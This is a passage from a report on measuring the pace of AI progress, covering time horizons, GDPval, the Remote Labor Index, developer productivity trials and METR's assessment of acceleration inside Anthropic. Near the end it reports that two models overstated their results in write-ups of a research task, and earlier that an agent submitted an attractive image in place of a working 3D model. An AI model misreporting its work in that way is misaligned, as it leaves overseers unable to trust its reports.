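At the other end of the scale, a system that could do everything people can do might have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived, even if capability rose steadily by some other measure. Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, but METR's original tasks involve none, so a "three-year horizon" could mean three years of work with or without a manager's regular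 feedback.

### How much do modelling choices matter?

Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), warns that results are becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical model as the tasks saturate. His example is a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Older models' horizons changed less, so the mistake had also made the trend look steeper.

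METR fits a separate slope $\beta$ for each model. Barry tried one slope for all models, and this better predicted results held out of the fit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirms this on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate, and their agreement is weak support for the trend. Even with separate slopes, the two horizons aren't independent, because METR calculates both from the same two numbers. A model that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because its fitted curve has become flatter.

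Kwa considers the long-run slope sound but not the individual horizon estimates. Their errors have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and have grown since. He sees little point in caring whether a new model beats the last record by 10% or 20%. The measure is good enough for tracking pace over several years, but much less helpful for detecting a change of pace within the past few months, when models are near the limit of the test and how long the tasks take humans is most uncertain.

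### Comparing people and AI at equal cost

Longer tasks would not fix two other weaknesses. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information, because a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. A time horizon also doesn't specify how much computing power the model may use, which matters when using more keeps improving its results.

METR has compared alternatives based on two curves. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score that an AI agent reaches after spending $x$ dollars, and $s_H(x)$ the score that a person reaches for the same money. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a person gains one point for every $1,000, while the agent's score is $\sqrt{x/250}$. The agent improves quickly at first and then slows down. The same two curves give very different numbers:

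| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost of $1,000 | $s_A(1000)$ | 2 points |
| Cost of a fixed score of 3 points | $s_A^{-1}(3)$ | $2,250 |
| Human cost of matching $1,000 of agent work | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(1000))$ | $2,000 |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest $x$ at which $s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)$ | $4,000 |
| Largest saving from using the agent | Maximum of $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x$ | $1,000 |
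| Human cost divided by agent cost, at 1 point | $s_H^{-1}(1)/s_A^{-1}(1)$ | 4 |

The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people are better value than AI. In the example, the agent gets more done than a person on any budget below $4,000. But it works best to use both, switching from the agent to a person after the first $1,000, when the agent's next dollar buys no more than a person's. This saves $1,000 compared with hiring a person for all the work.

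METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the nanoGPT training competition. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind the other improvements. Each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The total human effort was worth about $250,000.

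METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

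The competition's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas people often find changes that also help with other models. METR concludes that agents working alone had done little to speed up progress on nanoGPT compared with $250,000 of human effort. The result doesn't cover people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

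The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% speed-up costs $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 and GPT-5.5's to $9,400. If it costs $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The true human cost is probably above METR's estimate, since one contributor spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas that METR didn't assign to any record.

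So far the expenditure horizon can't replace the time horizon as a measure of pace. A rise from zero to $3,300 is clearly an improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. METR has published the expenditure horizon for only one problem, and The Decoder notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The method also works best where improvement is gradual and easy to verify, conditions that much of AI research doesn't meet.

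The horizon will eventually stop working as a measure, even on suitable problems. Once agents do better than people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR's ratio of human cost to agent cost would still be usable, as long as people can reach the chosen score.

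## Do tests of paid work and productivity studies agree?

METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score, and most jobs are not like that. Some researchers therefore test AI on paid work, while others measure how much AI tools increase people's productivity. These methods give widely different estimates of how much AI can do, but their estimates of how fast it is improving differ less.

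### GDPval

OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). These are the occupations in each sector whose workers together earn the most, among those where at least 60% of the job is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote for a client.

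An expert from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The grading isn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. It is also partly subjective, since two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

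Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first GDPval results, 47.6%. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports later scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a long table of professional tests but no GDPval score, perhaps because the test leaves so little room for improvement.

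A score of 85% doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of these jobs, because every task comes with the information needed to do it and the model never has to ask a client what they meant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to work out more of the context themselves.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version with an AI judge and reports Elo ratings, which have no 100% ceiling. It sets human experts' work at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 1861 in July. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads a slightly revised version of the test with 1866. Taken literally, Opus 5's 861-point lead over the experts means the judge would prefer its work to theirs about 99% of the time.

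More capable models don't always get higher ratings. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did better on most other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so Astra may have done less work on each.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built their test from whole projects that freelancers had already sold to clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields that took professionals over 6,000 hours. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular set of instruments.

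Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that at the launch in 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. By July 2026 the rates were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

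The center also tried an AI judge, calibrated on earlier models. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8 were two to three times too high. Judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right software and inspecting it, the same skill the AI workers lack. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The AI judge for GDPval may have a similar weakness, so its Elo ratings are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring their lead over people.

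### Different levels, similar slopes

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham link the gap to the length of the tasks and the kind of output. Remote Labor Index projects average 29 hours, compared with seven for GDPval tasks. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly involve producing images, video, audio and 3D models, where AI is weaker. At first, models also had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed, which held them back.

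Length is probably the least important of these reasons. Models succeed about as often on long projects in the Remote Labor Index as on short ones, so the center can't calculate a time horizon from it. The best model also scored 30% in February on APEX-Agents, which tests banking, consulting and law tasks that take experts only about two hours. Those tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files and were deliberately made hard for AI.

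Neither test's score measures the share of paid work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out physical work and anything that involves talking to people, and the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening.

The slopes are much closer together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have scores on both tests:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in percentage points | Factor by which the odds of success rose |
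|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | 84.9% | 14 | 2.3 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 6.3% | 4 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.5 improved more than three times as much on GDPval as on the other test, measured in percentage points. But scores are near the maximum on one test and near the minimum on the other. Comparing odds instead of percentage points largely corrects for this.

The agreement could be luck. On the Remote Labor Index, these rates correspond to 6 and 15 projects out of 240, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 7. The center also gave GPT-5.5 better tools than earlier models had, including a second agent that criticises each draft, and some of the gain must come from those tools. The rise in the best score from 2.5% to 15.8% also reflects both better models and a better set-up. To separate the two effects, the center would have to run an old model with the new tools.

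### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software allows a more direct check on a benchmark, because a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept a model's work. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to grade solutions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

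Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

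Maintainers' approval rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if only record-setting models count. There would be some difference even if maintainers always approved half of the changes that pass. A rise from 40% to 60% on the tests would then become a rise from 20% to 30% in approvals, which is half as many points, though both scores grow by half. So the study is strong evidence that the benchmark overstates usefulness, but only weak evidence that it overstates the pace of progress.

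Approval rates can miss progress too. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's rejected changes now passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and nobody has repeated the study with current models. OpenAI has also stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

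### Timing developers with and without AI

A model that often needs correcting could still save its user time, and the best way to find out is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one conducted for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do, each taking about two hours, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

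The effect is

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

This result covers models from early 2025 and developers who knew their code extremely well, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not hold for other settings or later models. The finding that the developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points has held up better.

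METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, and the interval again included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

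Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. But if the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect. The better AI gets, the more jobs like those two there will be, so a trial of this kind could keep showing no effect while the true benefit grows.

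The bias is presumably much smaller than that, since METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and jobs. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% saving on jobs where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall. However, this covers only the jobs developers were willing to submit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a job had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. Using the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work.

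### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. In one that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was 3 times.

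Estimates of speed-up are higher partly because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week. Without AI, the researcher wouldn't have built it, because it wasn't worth a week of work. A survey that measures only speed still counts it as a large gain.

Even the value estimates may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

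The survey is more useful for the trend. The median worker put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If workers exaggerated the gain by the same factor for both 2025 and 2026, the growth between those years would still be about 1.5-fold.

The trials point to a similar change. Developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, so AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of $1.19/0.82 \approx 1.45$ in well under a year. The intervals allow anything from almost no improvement to a doubling, and the first figure covers all 16 developers while the second covers only the ten who returned. The survey's 2025 figure also depends on people's memory, although it matches what workers said in surveys at the time.

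The two methods disagree on whether AI was helping in March 2025, but they give roughly the same improvement since. That improvement is fairly slow compared with the growth in the length of tasks that models can finish, which is about sevenfold a year in METR's January series. The two rates are compatible, because a model that can handle a job seven times as long doesn't make its user seven times as productive. The user still has to decide what to ask for and check the result.

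### Has AI raised productivity in the whole economy?

AI affects economic statistics in two ways, and only one depends on what the models can do. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of building data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Both estimates measure extra demand, so they would be much the same if the data centres were unused.

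The effect of using AI should appear in labour productivity, the output of an hour's work. Furman, a former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that US labour productivity had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point over the whole period. That would be about a thirtieth of the total growth.

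Productivity growth of 2.1% is above the 1.6% average since 2007 but below the 2.3% average from 1947 to 2007, according to figures in ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues doubt that AI explains the recent improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), they conclude that the improvement mostly began before generative AI was widely used, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far.

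Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity growth, so the data can hardly show whether its effect is speeding up. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that companies are starting to benefit from AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the growth of 2024 and 2025 was no "AI miracle" and that productivity growth had slowed in 2026.

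### Why productivity lags behind capability

Like revenue, productivity responds only after people adopt a model. Carollo and colleagues find that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, and Furman thinks perhaps 10% have worked out how to get large gains from it. He expects that productivity would rise as other companies caught up, even if models stopped improving today.

Companies also have to reorganise. Before electric motors, factories ran their machines with belts from one large engine. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign theirs. During such a change, productivity can fall at first because staff spend time learning the new technology without producing more. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve, and Furman believes some companies are now in the dip. Liberty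 Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, illustrates how such a transition can happen while the technology keeps advancing.

The third cause of delay is bottleneck tasks, the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

When AI can do half of a job, doubling its speed on that half makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast. At ten times the speed the factor is 1.82, and it stays below 2 however fast AI gets. For this reason, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time planning and checking. But if AI learns to do 90% of the job at ten times the speed, the factor is 5.3. So even if models improve at a rapid, steady pace, productivity could stay nearly flat for years and then rise sharply when they take over the last few tasks.

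A flat productivity series is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. Suppose the chance of seeing only a small effect by 2026 was 95% if capability was growing slowly and 80% if it was growing fast. Seeing a small effect would then raise the odds of slow progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The evidence would get stronger with time. If nearly every company had used AI heavily for ten years and productivity still hadn't moved, it would be hard to believe that the models had become much more useful.

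## How fast is progress inside the AI companies?

Staff at AI companies get new models before anyone else and use them far more heavily than most customers. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 per working year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Because models can do more with more computing power, the same model may be considerably more capable inside the company than outside it.

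Unreleased models distort the measured pace of progress only when the delay before release changes. If companies always released a model four months after finishing it, public scores would be four months out of date but would still rise at the right pace. If the delay instead grew from two months to six over a year, the public frontier would advance by only eight months' worth of progress in that year, so progress would look a third slower than it is.

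Including unreleased models changes the trend at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make from a chart that includes the unreleased models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That chart comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed outside study of progress within an AI company. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased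 models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyze the data. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and a factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

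When METR includes models from all developers, the factor is only 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures understate how fast it was improving before October 2025, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the other developers' scores a less reliable guide to capability.

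Epoch AI's public index offers a rough check. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, close to the 14 in Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. If the two scales are comparable, the indices differ only over the last year. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, Anthropic would now be about 13 months ahead of the old trend, but Claude Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead of Epoch AI's line. This is partly because Epoch AI fitted that line to models released up to September 2026, so any acceleration before then has already made the line steeper. Anthropic's unreleased models may explain more of the difference.

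The AECI data also fit a mixture of a jump and a smaller acceleration. In dprkay's version, scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that such a jump could come from training a larger type of model, after which progress might slow again. However, METR saw Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR also argues against a jump with no change of slope. The difference affects forecasts that extend the trend, because a jump raises capability once while a steeper slope keeps adding to it.

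Many informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

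METR disclosed weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

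An episode from August shows how much a company's public wording can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2", which would have been equally true of a factor of 1.2. In a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it was more likely to be lower. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

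The difference mattered because one of Anthropic's own safety rules applies at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration does AI cause?

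METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would require of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The starting point is effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at logarithmic rates $g_C$ and $g_A$, effective compute grows at $g_C + g_A$. To double that sum without faster growth in training compute, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

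$$\frac{2(g_C+g_A) - g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}.$$

The factor is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$ matter equally:

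$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto L^{1/2}E^{1/2}.$$

With $E$ on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the required speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary factor is around 10 after several months of this. A factor of 10 means researchers do everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

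The assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path is the weak point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute as well. The calculation uses a model by Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}E^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes labour $K$ times as productive and the company also increases research compute $K$-fold, software progress speeds up by a factor of $K^{0.55}K^{0.45} = K$. Doubling or tripling the pace of software progress then requires only a two- to threefold gain in labour productivity, instead of Cotra's four- to ninefold. AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

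The split depends on how far compute followed labour. Let $x$ be the increase in research compute as a fraction of the increase in labour, both in logarithms. Of the acceleration that the two produce together,

$$\text{AI's share} = \frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45x}.$$

At $x = 1$ the share is 55%. It reaches 80% only if $x$ is about 0.3, meaning Anthropic made less than a third of the adjustment the model recommends. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that constantly reviews how it uses its compute. The summary also quotes Anthropic staff from METR's interviews. One described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another named ideas and compute as the only remaining bottlenecks. Both remarks are consistent with Anthropic running many more experiments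 than it used to.

Tadepalli's argument describes what a rational company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what Anthropic did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public statements don't rule it out for research compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes compute for customers, so it is weak evidence about research compute. Since research compute was already growing before October 2025, it could have caused an acceleration only by growing faster than before.

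The price of compute also matters. Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit costs the same, and Barlark reports that AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term capacity in the third quarter than under its long-term contracts, so the assumption is probably somewhat wrong, but Anthropic hasn't published the prices needed to calculate by how much.

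The two sides may also mean different things by "due to AI". In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, so someone could fairly credit AI with both the productivity and the compute. Separating the two is more useful for policy, because if research compute accounts for nearly half of the acceleration, limiting it would slow progress considerably. Tadepalli favours such limits for this reason.

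Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress became faster, so anyone who thinks AI contributed little must believe either that hiring or experiment compute accelerated, or that each unit of research effort now produces more progress than before. The latter would itself make self-sustaining acceleration more likely. Davidson also thinks the assessment is evidence against only the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra research labour barely helps. Compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace.

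### Code and surveys

Cotra and Tadepalli differ most on labour speed-up, and several internal figures are relevant. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

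Thomas Kwa's analysis for METR turns the code figure into an estimate of research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that the two halves matter equally. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

$$\text{gain in research output} = 8^{1/2} \approx 2.8.$$

Kwa gets nearly the same answer whether code can replace other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend almost all their time coding, so some of the eightfold increase comes from extra hours of coding and the gain per hour must be smaller. In Greenblatt's model, a 2.8-fold labour speed-up with no extra compute makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

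The biggest doubt is how much of the new code is useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and a gain in output of about 2.1 times. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of it might have very little value, which would lower the gain to about 1.6 times. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code volume was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to eightfold. His central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times, which is within Tadepalli's range of 2 to 3 and well below Cotra's 10. But it assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, and it describes models from the spring.

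Staff give much higher numbers. Cotra cites informal reports that they now get about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models, compared with fourfold in the earlier survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping all its AI tools and having its technical staff work four times as fast without them. The post calls this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a 1.6-fold speed-up for engineering and only about 1.15-fold for AI progress as a whole.

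The surveys also have specific faults. METR (2026) gave little weight to one that Anthropic used in a February risk report, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The match between Cotra's 10 and the reported 12 is therefore weak support, especially since developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

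### Tests of AI on research tasks

Randomised trials avoid the problem of self-assessment, but people are reluctant to work without AI. METR got round this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. They all worked on the same problem, making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

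This was a pilot with one clearly defined task, and it measured only the gain from one model to another. Four such gains would multiply to a factor of about 10, but no trial has measured the combined gain. If METR repeated the experiment with each new model, it could track the pace of research uplift without relying on anyone's memory or mood.

Other internal tests show rapid progress on coding. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

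OpenAI's figures are closer to everyday research. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 23% in March, so the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. But success was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code that serves models, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if the agents stayed the same. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate understates progress if they give better agents harder tasks and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents. OpenAI could remove both effects by publishing the rate for a fixed sample of tasks.

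None of these figures shows that AI can produce the ideas behind a better model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

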